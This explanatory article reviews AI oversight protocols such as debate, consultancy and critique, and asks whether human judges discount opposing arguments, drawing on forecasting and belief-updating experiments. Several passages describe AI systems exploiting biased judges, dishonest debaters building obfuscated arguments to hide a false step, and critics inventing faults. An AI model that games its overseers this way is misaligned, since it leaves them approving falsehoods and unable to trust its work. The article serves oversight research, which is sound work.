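# Do human judges discount the opposing argument in AI debate, consultancy and critique?

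## What are two-sided oversight protocols, and where does a judge's first impression come from?

Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let a weaker overseer supervise an AI system whose work the overseer cannot fully check. Several of these methods give a judge, either a person or a smaller, more trusted AI model, a case for and a case against an answer, and rely on the judge's verdict. These two-sided protocols help only if the judge weighs the case that contradicts their first impression, which is the answer they leaned towards before reading both cases. People may not do this. For example, forecasters given an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario appear to have used the one that fitted their first reading of the data and discounted the other.

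The need for help comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more common. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out that this method exploits the fact that people usually find it faster and easier to evaluate an output than to produce an ideal one. They expect this advantage to run out as models improve, until even seasoned experts cannot reliably tell whether an answer is correct. Some tasks are already hard to evaluate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) observe that confirming the solution to a graduate-level physics problem takes expertise, and that evaluating a literature review takes a great deal of time. In his talk *Empirical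 Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy, which readers can hardly correct or improve if they do not understand the science behind it.

The proposed remedy is to let AI systems assist the judge. This assumes that evaluating the assistance is simpler than evaluating the original work, as *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.

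During training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward. In the scheme that *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examines, a human approves one of two competing answers, and the system that gave it receives the reward. Arnesen and colleagues used a finer signal, rewarding each speech according to the judge's expected final confidence in the speaker's position. To save human time, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most cases. That model would also learn the judges' habits, good and bad. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that approving a wrong answer teaches a system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. If verdicts are biased in one direction, a system may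 learn to exploit that bias.

Outside training, the judge's verdict is a decision about whether to trust the model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes the ordinary case, where a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer and hears arguments only from that model.

### Five protocols and one question

An example from McAleese and colleagues can illustrate all the protocols. A user asks an AI system for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". The system writes a function that checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". This check would also accept files in a neighbouring directory called "/safedir-old", so the function is insecure, although it looks secure at a glance. Suppose the judge can understand this flaw once somebody points it out, but would probably not have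 found it alone.

**Debate** sets two AI systems against each other. In the version of Irving and colleagues, both receive the question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. Suppose Alice answers that the function is secure and Bob answers that it is not. Alice says that a path can pass only if it begins with "/safedir". Bob points out that "/safedir-old" also begins that way. Alice replies that the machine has no such directory, and Bob replies that any user who can create directories can make one. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. The exchange stops when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, or at a fixed limit. It should not stop when the judge feels ready to decide, because the next statement might change the judge's mind.

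The judge in a debate first sees the question and the two rival answers, then an opening statement from one of the debaters, depending on the design. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, always printed Alice's argument above Bob's, even when the two wrote simultaneously and could not see each other's arguments for that round. Arnesen and colleagues randomised the order.

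Designs also differ in who chooses the sides. Irving and colleagues let both debaters pick their answers, even the same one, so that nobody has to lie. Experimenters have more often assigned the debaters opposite answers. Kenton and colleagues also studied open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would itself have chosen and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues instead let the second debater agree or disagree with the first one's answer.

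In **assigned consultancy**, a single AI system, the consultant, defends an answer chosen by the experimenter, which is wrong half the time. Researchers use it mainly as a baseline for measuring debate. The consultant argues for its answer, for example that a function is secure. In some versions the judge asks questions, and after a fixed number of rounds the judge decides. The judge sees one side's case first and never sees an independent case for the other, so any opposition has to come from the judge's own questions and doubts. A judge who knows that the side was assigned at random has no reason to treat it as evidence of the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues describe the arrangement as a worst-case imitation of human feedback, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

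In **open consultancy**, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for instead of having it assigned by coin toss, so the judge first sees the answer the system favors, together with the reasons for it. This is closer to everyday use. The choice of side also gives a sensible judge some evidence. If the system is usually right about code, its answer that the function is secure is a reason to believe so, even before the judge reads any argument. Elasky and colleagues prefer to compare debate with open consultancy, arguing that a consultant who must defend an answer it would not endorse makes an artificially weak opponent.

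**Double consultancy**, which Arnesen and colleagues introduced, is two-sided. One consultant writes a case that the function is secure, another writes a case that it is not, and the judge reads both together before giving a single verdict. Neither consultant sees the other's case, so neither can answer it. Bob may well mention "/safedir-old", but Alice cannot respond, and the judge has to work out alone how the two cases bear on each other. The judge first reads whichever case the experimenter has put at the top. The protocol is useful for research because comparing it with debate isolates the value of rebuttal.

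In **critique-based oversight**, the judge first sees the user's request and the function, then an AI-written list of the function's faults. McAleese and colleagues had their critic model attach each comment to a quoted passage, so a remark about similarly named directories would appear beside the line that tests the path. Nobody argues in the function's defence, but the function looks competent, and the judge may have silently approved it before reaching the list. The existence of a critique doesn't show that anything is wrong, because critics can invent faults, and Saunders and colleagues made their model criticise even perfect answers. The judge therefore has good reason to doubt some objections, but it is hard to tell which ones.

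### Why debate should favour the truth

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If Alice defends the faulty function, she has to keep a false account consistent while Bob chooses where to attack it. Bob only needs to find one path that passes the test but should not. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope the game will settle into an equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can and neither would gain by changing strategy.

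They support the hope with an analogy from the theory of computation. The judge is an algorithm *H* that must finish in polynomial time (roughly, quickly) and returns 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Working alone on a question *q*, the judge computes *H(q)* and can settle only the problems in the class P, those with quick solutions. If one adviser may supply evidence *x*, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H(q, x)* = 1". These make up the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check though perhaps slow to find. If an opponent may then answer with any *y*, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H(q, x, y)* = 1". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question and both sides play optimally, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the very large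 class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

The theorem, however, uses a judge *H* chosen for each problem to decide the last small step correctly. Whether a human judge would also decide that step correctly is an empirical question. Irving and colleagues explicitly call the argument an analogy.

Obfuscated arguments raise another objection to the premise, one unrelated to the judge's leanings. In these arguments, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) from Google DeepMind, a dishonest debater builds a case so tangled that the opponent cannot efficiently find the false step. The honest debater's silence is then weak evidence that the case is sound. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, offers a partial answer, which is to ask judges for probabilities as well as a choice, so that a judge who has learned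 nothing from a confusing debate can report low confidence. This helps only to the extent that judges know when they are confused, and a judge who arrived with a firm opinion may not feel confused.

### Where a first impression comes from

Judges can form an opinion from what they already know or believe about the subject. Irving and colleagues list this among their reasons to worry. Alice may open with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and perhaps nothing Bob says will change the judge's mind. They connect this with belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one believes its conclusion rather than whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A programmer who has used the same path test for years without trouble has such an opinion before the debate begins.

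Sometimes the experimenter asks judges for their first impression. For a sample debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) told judges to read the question and the two answers, then note how confident they were about whose claim was true before reading the arguments. Researchers can measure later changes of opinion against this initial guess. Writing the guess down may also commit the judge to it a little, so asking for a first impression could strengthen it.

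A judge's first impression can also come from the AI system's answer if the judge sees it in advance, as always happens with critique. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal judge as one who has no prior leaning and does not know which side the system favours, but they doubt that such judges will often be available in practice. Even a judge who has not seen the answer may guess what it is. If the judge starts with no view and sees no answer in advance, the first speaker's account can still create the impression because it comes first. For example, a judge who has already read Alice's explanation of the path test sees "/safedir-old" as an exception to that explanation.

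A judge's first impression can also come from general trust in the system, which is less specific to the question. Recchia and colleagues suggest that even highly trained judges may assume the model is extremely competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, trace such trust to a system's reputation and a user's own good experiences with it. Relying on any of these sources is not an error in itself, since experience with code is evidence about code and a system's good record is evidence about its next answer.

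### Confirmation bias, automation bias and anchoring

Three biases could turn an impression into a wrong verdict, and writers on AI often mention them together. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what a person already believes. A judge who thinks the function is secure, for whatever reason, reads Alice's case charitably and looks for flaws in Bob's.

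Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and pay too little attention to signs that it is wrong. A judge can have this bias without an earlier opinion about the function, as long as they know a machine has assessed it.

Anchoring is the disproportionate influence of the first piece of information on a later judgement, whether or not that information is accurate or relevant. The anchor does not have to come from a machine, and it can influence a judge who has no prior belief.

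Confirmation bias, automation bias and anchoring overlap. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats confirmation bias separately, as selective processing of information, but counts anchoring on a system's advice as a facet of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", which is close to how a two-sided protocol fails. The three are easiest to tell apart when they favour different verdicts. Suppose a judge suspects that the function is insecure, and the system then declares it secure. Confirmation bias favours "insecure" and automation bias favours "secure", while the anchor could be either the judge's own guess or the system's answer. If instead the judge has no opinion and the system's answer comes first, all three predict the same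 verdict, so the verdict cannot show which was at work.

In debate, both speakers are machines, so judges who defer to machines have no reason to favor either side unless they know, or think they know, which answer the system really prefers. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the user follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that was within easy reach, from strong automation bias, in which the user is aware of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. A two-sided protocol makes the weak form less likely by putting Bob's objection on the page, at least for a judge who reads to the end. It does nothing by itself to stop a judge who understands the objection from approving the function because the system presumably knows better.

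Irving and Askell saw early that the whole method depended on such judges. Their paper called for social scientists to study the human side of AI safety, at first with people playing the debaters, because the language models of 2019 could not yet hold a serious debate. They thought a biased judge might still do well if the judge adjusted once an honest debater exposed the bias. But they warned that a judge with too much confirmation bias might welcome misleading evidence and refuse to hear why it was wrong, and that the best strategy against such a judge could be a malicious one. Debate would then correct the errors of strong judges and amplify those of weak ones, with a threshold of ability somewhere between. Irving and Askell called this threshold an intuition, and they did not know on which side of it people would fall.

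## What did experiments with forecasters and opposing scenarios find?

The forecasting result behind the worry about AI judges comes from a single experiment. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students charts showing 20 weeks of weekly demand for six mobile phones and tablets, and asked them to forecast demand in week 21. The students also gave the probability that actual demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units of each product to make, with a total capacity of 750 units.

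The researchers generated each product's demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units. The noise had a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 12.5 units for three products and 25 units for the other three. No series had a trend, so a high or low figure in week 20 didn't help predict week 21. The best forecast was always 125, and a student could get close to it by averaging the 20 weeks.

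Twenty-three students saw only the charts. The other 45 also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. For a phone called Product K, the best case described a well-designed phone with good reviews and a sensible price. The worst case described a dispute with the supplier of a key part, which might put off customers who heard about it. Of the 45 students, 23 read a weak version, with "slightly higher" or "somewhat lower" demand, and 22 read a strong version, with much the same stories in more emphatic language.

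Goodwin and colleagues found that scenarios made forecasts worse, though there was some reason to hope they would help. Forecasters usually underestimate how widely outcomes can vary, and reading about two extreme futures might have reminded them. Students without scenarios missed the true value of 125 by 16.88 units on average, compared with 24.27 units for those who read weak scenarios and 23.37 for those who read strong ones. The three groups differed significantly (p = 0.004), but the difference between weak and strong scenarios was not statistically significant. A commercial forecasting program, given the same 20 weeks of data, missed by 10.67 units.

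The scenarios did not eliminate overconfidence either. Goodwin and colleagues calculated the standard deviation implied by each student's stated confidence. For example, a student who forecasts 140 units and is 80% sure of being within 5% implies a standard deviation of about 5.5 units, less than half the true figure even for the steadier products. Of 408 such estimates, 402 were too low, and the groups did not differ significantly.

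Students who saw scenarios also made worse production plans. Expected sales averaged 665 units without scenarios, 628 with weak ones and 643 with strong ones. Making 125 units of every product would have given about 696. To find out why the plans were worse, the researchers replaced each student's forecast with the program's, kept the amount by which the student had chosen to produce more or less than the forecast, and adjusted the total to 750. The groups then no longer differed significantly, which suggests that the scenarios harmed the plans mainly by making the forecasts less accurate.

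### Where the extra error came from

Earlier research had found that people who forecast a flat series give too much weight to the latest figure. Goodwin and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to see how strongly that figure pulled the forecasts, and whether scenarios changed the pull. Let *d* be the distance between the last observation and the average of the series. For the low-noise products, leaving out constant terms that did not differ significantly from zero, the results were:

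- without scenarios, forecast − 125 ≈ 1.06 × *d*
- with scenarios, forecast − 125 ≈ 1.52 × *d*

The correct multiplier is zero, because the last observation differs from the others only by chance. The increase of 0.46 had a standard error of 0.13 (p = 0.001). High noise raised both multipliers by another 0.18.

If a low-noise series averages 125 and ends at 145, so that *d* is 20, a typical student without scenarios forecasts about 146, close to the last figure. A typical student with scenarios forecasts about 155, as though demand had started to rise and would keep rising. If the series ends at 105 instead, the forecasts are about 104 without scenarios and 95 with them.

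Goodwin and colleagues conclude that students attended to the scenario that agreed with the latest figure and discounted the other one. Every student in the scenario groups read both a best case and a worst case. If the two had influenced forecasts equally in opposite directions, their effects would have cancelled out and the multiplier would have stayed near 1.06. Instead, the forecasts moved further up when the chart ended high and further down when it ended low. If one kind of scenario had been more persuasive whatever the chart looked like, all the forecasts would have shifted the same way. But the average direction of error hardly differed between the groups (p = 0.785), so a general preference for good news is an unlikely explanation. The researchers connect their conclusion with earlier findings that people who receive several cues tend to ignore the one that disagrees with the rest.

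The students did not notice the harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the scenarios' usefulness for constructing forecasts at 4.38 in the weak group and 4.25 in the strong group. Judges could likewise tell a developer that a two-sided protocol was helpful when it was making their verdicts worse.

### Did the students really ignore the opposing scenario?

Nobody measured what the students read, how long they spent on it or what they remembered. Nobody asked them for a forecast before they saw the scenarios either, so their first impression is inferred from the chart. The only evidence for discounting is the pattern in the final forecasts.

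The most important gap is that no group read only one scenario. If a group had read only the scenario agreeing with the chart, and its multiplier had also been 1.52, the opposing scenario would have had no effect, as the simplest discounting account predicts. A multiplier of, say, 1.9 would mean that the opposing scenario had lowered the multiplier for students who read both, though not enough to undo the harm. A multiplier of 1.2 would mean that the opposing scenario had raised it. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases.

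The students' forecasts may have been more reasonable than their scores imply. Both scenarios suggested that demand might be about to change, so someone who took both seriously could reasonably treat a high figure in week 20 as the start of a rise. The researchers would still have counted this person as mistaken, because they scored every forecast against 125 regardless of the scenarios. However, this reasoning does not seem to justify a forecast well beyond the last observation.

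The similar results for weak and strong scenarios are hard to explain if students simply adopted the scenario they liked, because stronger wording should then have moved them further. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the wording may not have differed enough, or that people find it hard to turn the strength of a verbal argument into a number. In a later presentation of the same experiment, *Why/when can scenarios be harmful for judgmental demand forecasts*, Gönül, Goodwin and Önkal (2020) propose that a best-case scenario gave people a justification for believing in an upward movement they had already seen, and a worst-case scenario did the same for a fall. This explanation fits better, because if students only needed a reason to trust the chart, a mild reason might do as well as an emphatic one.

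### When the opposing scenario makes forecasts more extreme

A companion paper makes the missing comparison, though for a different task. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) report two experiments on forecasts of product demand and a stock market index. They asked people to forecast as if a particular scenario would come true. Some had seen only that scenario, while others had also seen its opposite.

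People who had seen both the best-case and worst-case scenarios gave more extreme forecasts than people who had seen only one. Their forecasts were higher for the best case and lower for the worst case, and they were more confident in them. The second scenario should have made no difference, because if a forecaster is told to assume that the supplier dispute happens, a story about good reviews and a strong economy belongs to another possible future.

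This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people skip the opposing account, because an account that nobody reads cannot change anyone's forecast. People seem to have compared the other scenario with it, which made the other scenario look more dramatic. The same thing could have happened in the demand experiment. A student whose chart ended high might have read the worst case, found the best case more optimistic by comparison, and raised the forecast further. The opposing scenario would then have had a negative weight, moving the forecast in the wrong direction, which is worse than having no effect.

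This explanation is limited because the two tasks differ. In the contrast experiments, researchers told people which scenario to assume, whereas students in the demand experiment had to work out for themselves how much each scenario mattered. Judging AI arguments resembles the students' task. Still, the result is a reason to include one-sided conditions when testing two-sided protocols. Without them, a researcher might mistake an opposing argument that backfires for one that judges ignore.

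### Pessimistic scenarios about one's own work

In the demand experiment the favoured scenario depended on the chart, but when people make forecasts about their own lives, they generally favour the optimistic scenario. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) describes five experiments on when people expect to finish a task. In the first, students described how they would complete a school assignment in a worst case, a best case or a realistic case. Those who described the worst case said that, if it happened, they would finish about 0.7 days after the deadline. But when asked when they would actually finish, they said 1.4 days before it, much the same as the other students.

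The third experiment came closest to a two-sided protocol. Students wrote both a best-case and a worst-case scenario before making a final prediction. On average, they expected to finish 2.9 days before the deadline in the best case and 0.4 days before it in the worst. Their final predictions fell between these figures, but this may not have been a compromise, because students who had written no scenarios made similar predictions. When Newby-Clark and colleagues related each student's final prediction to both scenarios, only the best case had a significant effect, regardless of which scenario the student had written first. The worst-case scenarios were more accurate on average, so the students would have done better if they had given them more weight.

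Both the students and outside raters found worst-case scenarios less plausible, which might explain why people ignore them. The fourth experiment therefore varied plausibility separately. Students wrote an optimistic or a pessimistic story about filing their income tax returns, and made it either likely or unlikely. Those who wrote a plausible optimistic story predicted they would finish 19.5 days before the deadline, compared with 11.9 days for those who wrote an implausible one. For pessimistic stories the figures were 14.0 and 15.8 days, and the difference was not significant. Plausibility therefore had a detectable effect only when the story was optimistic. A judge of AI systems who behaved the same way would notice whether an argument they liked was strong, but would treat all opposing arguments alike.

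In the fifth experiment, other students each read one of these tax stories and predicted when its author would file. They took pessimism seriously, predicting 6.4 days before the deadline after a pessimistic story and 21.6 days after an optimistic one, but they gave both kinds of story too much weight. Students who had written pessimistic stories actually filed about 13 days before the deadline, earlier than predicted. Those who had written optimistic stories filed later than predicted, and the error was even larger.

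Newby-Clark and colleagues attribute the contrast between authors and observers to motivation, since people want to believe that their own plans will work out. They acknowledge that the two groups differed in other ways. The authors knew far more about their own habits and plans, and they had made up the stories on instruction. People learn little from a disaster they were told to invent, so some of the authors' indifference may have been sensible. Observers had little information besides the story. Each observer read only one, so the experiment does not show how a neutral person weighs two.

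A judge with no stake in the answer resembles the observers more than the authors. That is mildly encouraging for oversight, but it suggests a different danger, that the judge may believe whatever they have just read. A judge who has already endorsed an answer, or who wants the system to be right, may behave more like the authors.

### Confidence, and later experiments

In *The use of multiple scenarios in sales forecasting* (1987), Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios along with a record of past sales. Goodwin and colleagues report that the scenarios made these forecasters more confident but not more accurate. Schnaars and Topol also suggested that people might settle on one favoured scenario and discount the rest, an idea that the later demand experiment took up.

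Other studies have found that considering alternative futures lowers confidence. Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that confidence rose in studies where researchers supplied the scenarios and fell in those where participants wrote their own. They suggest that people may find their own scenarios more plausible and relevant. Debate, consultancy and critique all give the judge ready-made arguments, so on this evidence they belong with the studies in which confidence rose. However, the pattern comes from comparing separate studies, and other differences between them could explain it.

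The demand researchers changed the design in later work. They had suggested studying groups, and *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020) describes an experiment in which 118 people first forecast demand alone, each with a chart, a computer model's forecast and either an optimistic or a pessimistic scenario. Each person then joined someone who had read the opposite kind of scenario, and the two agreed on a joint forecast.

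People working alone responded to both the scenario's outlook and the strength of its wording. This makes it less likely that people cannot translate strong wording into numbers, although these participants also had a model's forecast to adjust. In the joint forecasts, the effect of a strongly worded optimistic scenario depended on how strongly the pessimistic one was worded. The opposing account therefore seems to have had some influence when another person presented it. But a joint forecast may reflect politeness or persistence as much as persuasion, and two people can agree on an inaccurate forecast.

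There is still little evidence for discounting in particular, and the central result is based on 68 students and six artificial charts. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) say the field has too few experiments in general and that researchers have tested few of the 23 known approaches to creating scenarios.

### How scenarios differ from arguments

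These findings may not fully carry over to AI debate and other forms of oversight, because the two stories about Product K do not answer each other. The optimistic one never mentions the supplier, and the pessimistic one does not dispute the phone's good reviews. A student could accept one story and disregard the other without reading any objection to the one they accepted. In a debate about whether a function is secure, Bob can quote Alice's claim and give a counterexample. A judge who wants to side with Alice then has to overlook a fault in the argument they are relying on. That may be harder than disregarding a separate story, though a determined judge might still do it.

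Neither scenario has to be false. Product K could have both excellent reviews and a supplier in difficulty, and demand could fall anywhere between the two forecasts. A student who leans towards one story has misjudged its importance but may not believe anything untrue. When debaters defend incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong, so a judge who gives too little weight to the opposing side may approve a falsehood. The judge also has less room for compromise. A forecaster torn between 95 and 155 can write down 125, which would have been exactly right in this experiment, but a function is either secure or insecure, so a judge can at most express uncertainty as a probability.

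Of these protocols, double consultancy most resembles the forecasting task, because neither consultant responds to the other's case. But each consultant still tries to persuade the judge of an answer, and one of those answers is wrong.

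## How can discounting be told apart from fair weighing?

A judge who leans towards one answer and keeps it after reading both sides may have discounted the opposing argument, or may have weighed it fairly and found it too weak. The verdict is the same either way, so researchers need to know how far the opposing argument should have moved the judge, as well as how far it did.

### A model of weighing

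The comparison is easiest in log-odds, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50% and positive above that. An argument's strength is how much it should change the log-odds. An argument of strength 1 should multiply the odds in favour of its conclusion by about 2.7, and one of strength 2 by about 7.4.

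Call the argument that agrees with the judge's first impression congenial, and the one that contradicts it opposing. Then:

final log-odds = initial log-odds + *a* × (strength of congenial argument) − *b* × (strength of opposing argument)

A judge who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, has *a* = *b* = 1. Discounting means that *b* is smaller than *a*. If both weights are 0.5, the judge is cautious but impartial.

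Suppose a judge first thinks the path-checking function is 60% likely to be secure (log-odds of 0.41). Alice's case for "secure" has strength 1, and Bob's case against has strength 2. A judge who weighs both fairly ends at 0.41 + 1 − 2 = −0.59, a probability of about 0.36, and changes the verdict to "insecure". A judge who counts Bob's case at half its strength (*b* = 0.5) ends at 0.41 + 1 − 1 = 0.41. The probability stays at 0.60, so this judge approves the function and may well feel that the two cases cancelled out.

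The 0.60 alone is not enough to work out *b*, because a strength of 2 at half weight has the same effect as a strength of 1 at full weight. Hill (2017) argues in *Learning Together Slowly* that any pattern of learning can fit Bayes' rule unless researchers measure, or assume, how informative people take the evidence to be. The forecasting experiment has this gap because its researchers inferred discounting from the final forecasts without separately measuring how much influence the scenarios deserved.

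Hill used evidence of known strength. He asked 990 American adults how likely political statements were to be true, for example that median household income fell by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012. A computer then gave them four hints about each statement. They knew that each hint had a three-in-four chance of being right, which gave it a strength of log 3, or about 1.1. Hill paid them in a way that rewarded honest probabilities.

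Hints that agreed with a person's first belief had a weight of 1.06, not significantly different from 1, while hints that contradicted it had a weight of 0.59. With these values for *a* and *b*, the judge in the example would finish at 0.57 and approve the insecure function. Hill's participants still moved towards the truth on average, because a weight of 0.59 is below 1 but positive.

His regression also estimated a weight on the person's previous belief, which was 0.61 instead of 1. This means that, apart from the effect of the hints, opinions drifted towards 50%. The simple model leaves out this drift, and a researcher who used it could mistake the drift for the influence of opposing arguments.

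### Where an opposing argument loses its weight

The weight *b* covers every step from when the judge is shown the opposing argument to when they give a verdict. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, use a similar factor for voters who play down bad news about a politician they support. They point out that it can represent both voters who avoid the news and those who see it but pay no attention to it. A low *b* therefore shows that the opposing argument had less effect on the verdict, but not why. The judge may have skipped it, read it less attentively, thought it weaker than it was, or thought it strong and still left it out of the verdict.

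Reading times or eye tracking can show whether the judge read Bob's objection, but they are less useful for showing whether the judge weighed it fairly. *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* (Bardolph and Coulson, 2017) cites earlier research suggesting that people readily accept arguments that fit their views but spend longer on opposing ones, trying to undermine them. A judge who spends a long time on "/safedir-old" may therefore be taking in the objection or looking for a reason to dismiss it.

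Recall is a better test of attention. After the verdict, the researcher asks the judge to restate both cases from memory. Everyone forgets things, so the researcher compares how much the judge remembers of Bob's case with how much they remember of Alice's.

The researcher can ask the judge to rate the objection's strength to find out whether the judge thought it weak. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) call people's tendency to find arguments on their own side more convincing the "prior belief effect".

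The remaining possibility is that the judge thinks an argument is strong but does not use it. A researcher can detect this by comparing the judge's rating of the argument with how much the judge's belief changed. A judge who calls Bob's objection decisive but stays at 60% has understood it and failed to act on it. Hill's experiment comes close to isolating this failure, because his hints were short and he told people how accurate the hints were.

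Researchers should measure belief change by asking people for a probability before and after the arguments, rather than asking them whether their views have changed. Gerber and Green describe experiments by Miller and colleagues (1993) in which people reported that mixed evidence had hardened their opinions, but directly comparing their opinions before and after did not support this.

People can also rate opposing arguments lower and still be moved by them. Bardolph and Coulson had 124 students read arguments about issues such as animal testing and school uniforms. The students rated arguments higher when they already agreed with the conclusion. Yet arguments in favour of a policy moved opinions towards it, arguments against moved them away, and a mixture left them almost unchanged on average. These effects did not depend on which side a student had started on. A researcher with only the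 ratings would probably have reported that the students discounted the other side.

### When it is reasonable to doubt the other side

A low rating for an opposing argument may not be a mistake. Gerber and Green imagine a supervisor who has reviewed an employee's work, spoken to a dozen co-workers and concluded that the employee is doing badly. Another co-worker then says the employee is very capable. The supervisor has no separate reason to think this co-worker is less reliable than the others, but can reasonably suspect that the co-worker has poor judgement or saw the employee on an unusually good day.

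Gerber and Green report a similar finding about scientists from Koehler (1993). Parapsychologists and their critics both gave lower ratings to studies that contradicted their own position on extrasensory perception. These ratings could be fair if each camp had good grounds for its position.

Gerber and Green's model also limits this defence. Let σ₀² be the variance of the supervisor's old estimate, a measure of how uncertain it is, and σ₁² the variance of a single report. Bayes' rule then gives:

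new estimate = old estimate + (report − old estimate) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

If the old estimate rests entirely on twelve equally reliable reports, its variance is a twelfth of a single report's and the fraction is 1/13. A fair supervisor in this model therefore moves one thirteenth of the way towards the last co-worker's opinion, and never away from it.

A judge can doubt a source and still give what it says full weight. Suppose an adviser knows the answer half the time and otherwise guesses between two options, so it is right three times in four, like Hill's hints. The adviser then contradicts a judge who is 95% sure of an answer. By Bayes' rule, the judge should now think it only 9% likely that the adviser knew the answer, compared with 66% if the adviser had agreed. But the judge should still divide the odds on their answer by three, just as they should have multiplied them by three if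 the adviser had agreed. Judges can therefore rate agreeing and disagreeing advisers very differently even when *a* and *b* are both 1, so evidence of discounting has to come from changes in the judge's belief about the answer.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) extends the defence to changes in belief. It distinguishes biased evaluation, in which people rate opposing evidence as worse, from biased assimilation, in which people judge evidence in the light of a belief and then use it to strengthen that belief. Many psychologists accept that biased evaluation can be reasonable but condemn biased assimilation. Jern and colleagues argue that biased assimilation can be reasonable too.

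Their example involves four diseases, L1 and L2 in one class and Y1 and Y2 in another. A doctor initially gives L1 a probability of 40%, L2 25%, Y1 5% and Y2 30%, so the L class starts at 65%. A test names the true disease 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. The patient takes the test twice, and the results are L1 and Y1. At least one result is wrong, and the doctor has reason to doubt the Y1 result because Y1 was unlikely to begin with. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the L class rises to 82%. A colleague who starts with the L and Y probabilities swapped sees the same results and becomes surer of the Y class.

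In the weighting model, both results are equally accurate, but for the first doctor the L1 result has a strength of about 1.5 and the Y1 result 0.6. A researcher who assumed equal strengths would wrongly conclude that the doctor was discounting.

Jern and colleagues tried a similar problem on 417 people. Of those who had to say which result was more likely to be accurate before giving a final opinion, 43% became more certain when that was the correct response, compared with 22% when the correct response was not to change. Among those who did not have to choose between the results, the most common response was to become less certain, even when they should have become more certain. People can evidently reason as the doctor does, but many do not.

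In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) ask when fair weighing could polarize a whole population. They discuss an experiment in which Plous (1991) had people read about a false alarm that put American nuclear forces on heightened alert for three minutes before officials caught the error. Supporters of nuclear deterrence became more confident that it was safe, and opponents became more confident that it was unsafe.

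Readers who think working safeguards matter most would find the story reassuring, while those who think the original malfunction matters most would find it worrying. Most participants already knew of the incident, and the same priorities could have shaped their earlier opinions. In Benoît and Dubra's model, new evidence splits a population of equally well-informed, unbiased people along the lines of their earlier opinions only if it resembles the evidence behind those opinions and is equivocal, meaning that which side it supports depends on some further belief. Unfamiliar evidence may still divide people, but not systematically according to their earlier opinions.

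Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, objects that on standard Bayesian assumptions no set of background beliefs makes predictable polarization rational. Those assumptions require a person's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. A judge who expects every debate to make them surer of the first answer should therefore already be surer of it. This requirement is consistent with the case of the doctor, who became more certain after one pair of results but would have become less certain after others. It rules out what Jern and colleagues call inevitable belief reinforcement, as in a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green.

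Dorst himself thinks people can rationally predict their own polarization when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning the rational response to it is not obvious. Arguments about hard questions are often ambiguous in this sense, so the exception might apply to some judges.

### When the first impression is only a guess

Most of these defences rely on the first opinion being based on substantial evidence. The supervisor had a dozen reports and the doctor had statistics. A judge who leans 60% towards "secure" after a glance at the code has much less evidence. If the half-informed adviser contradicts this judge, the chance that the adviser knew the answer should be 44%, compared with 55% after agreement, so even the ratings should hardly differ. In Gerber and Green's formula, an old estimate no more precise than a single report should move at least halfway towards a contrary report.

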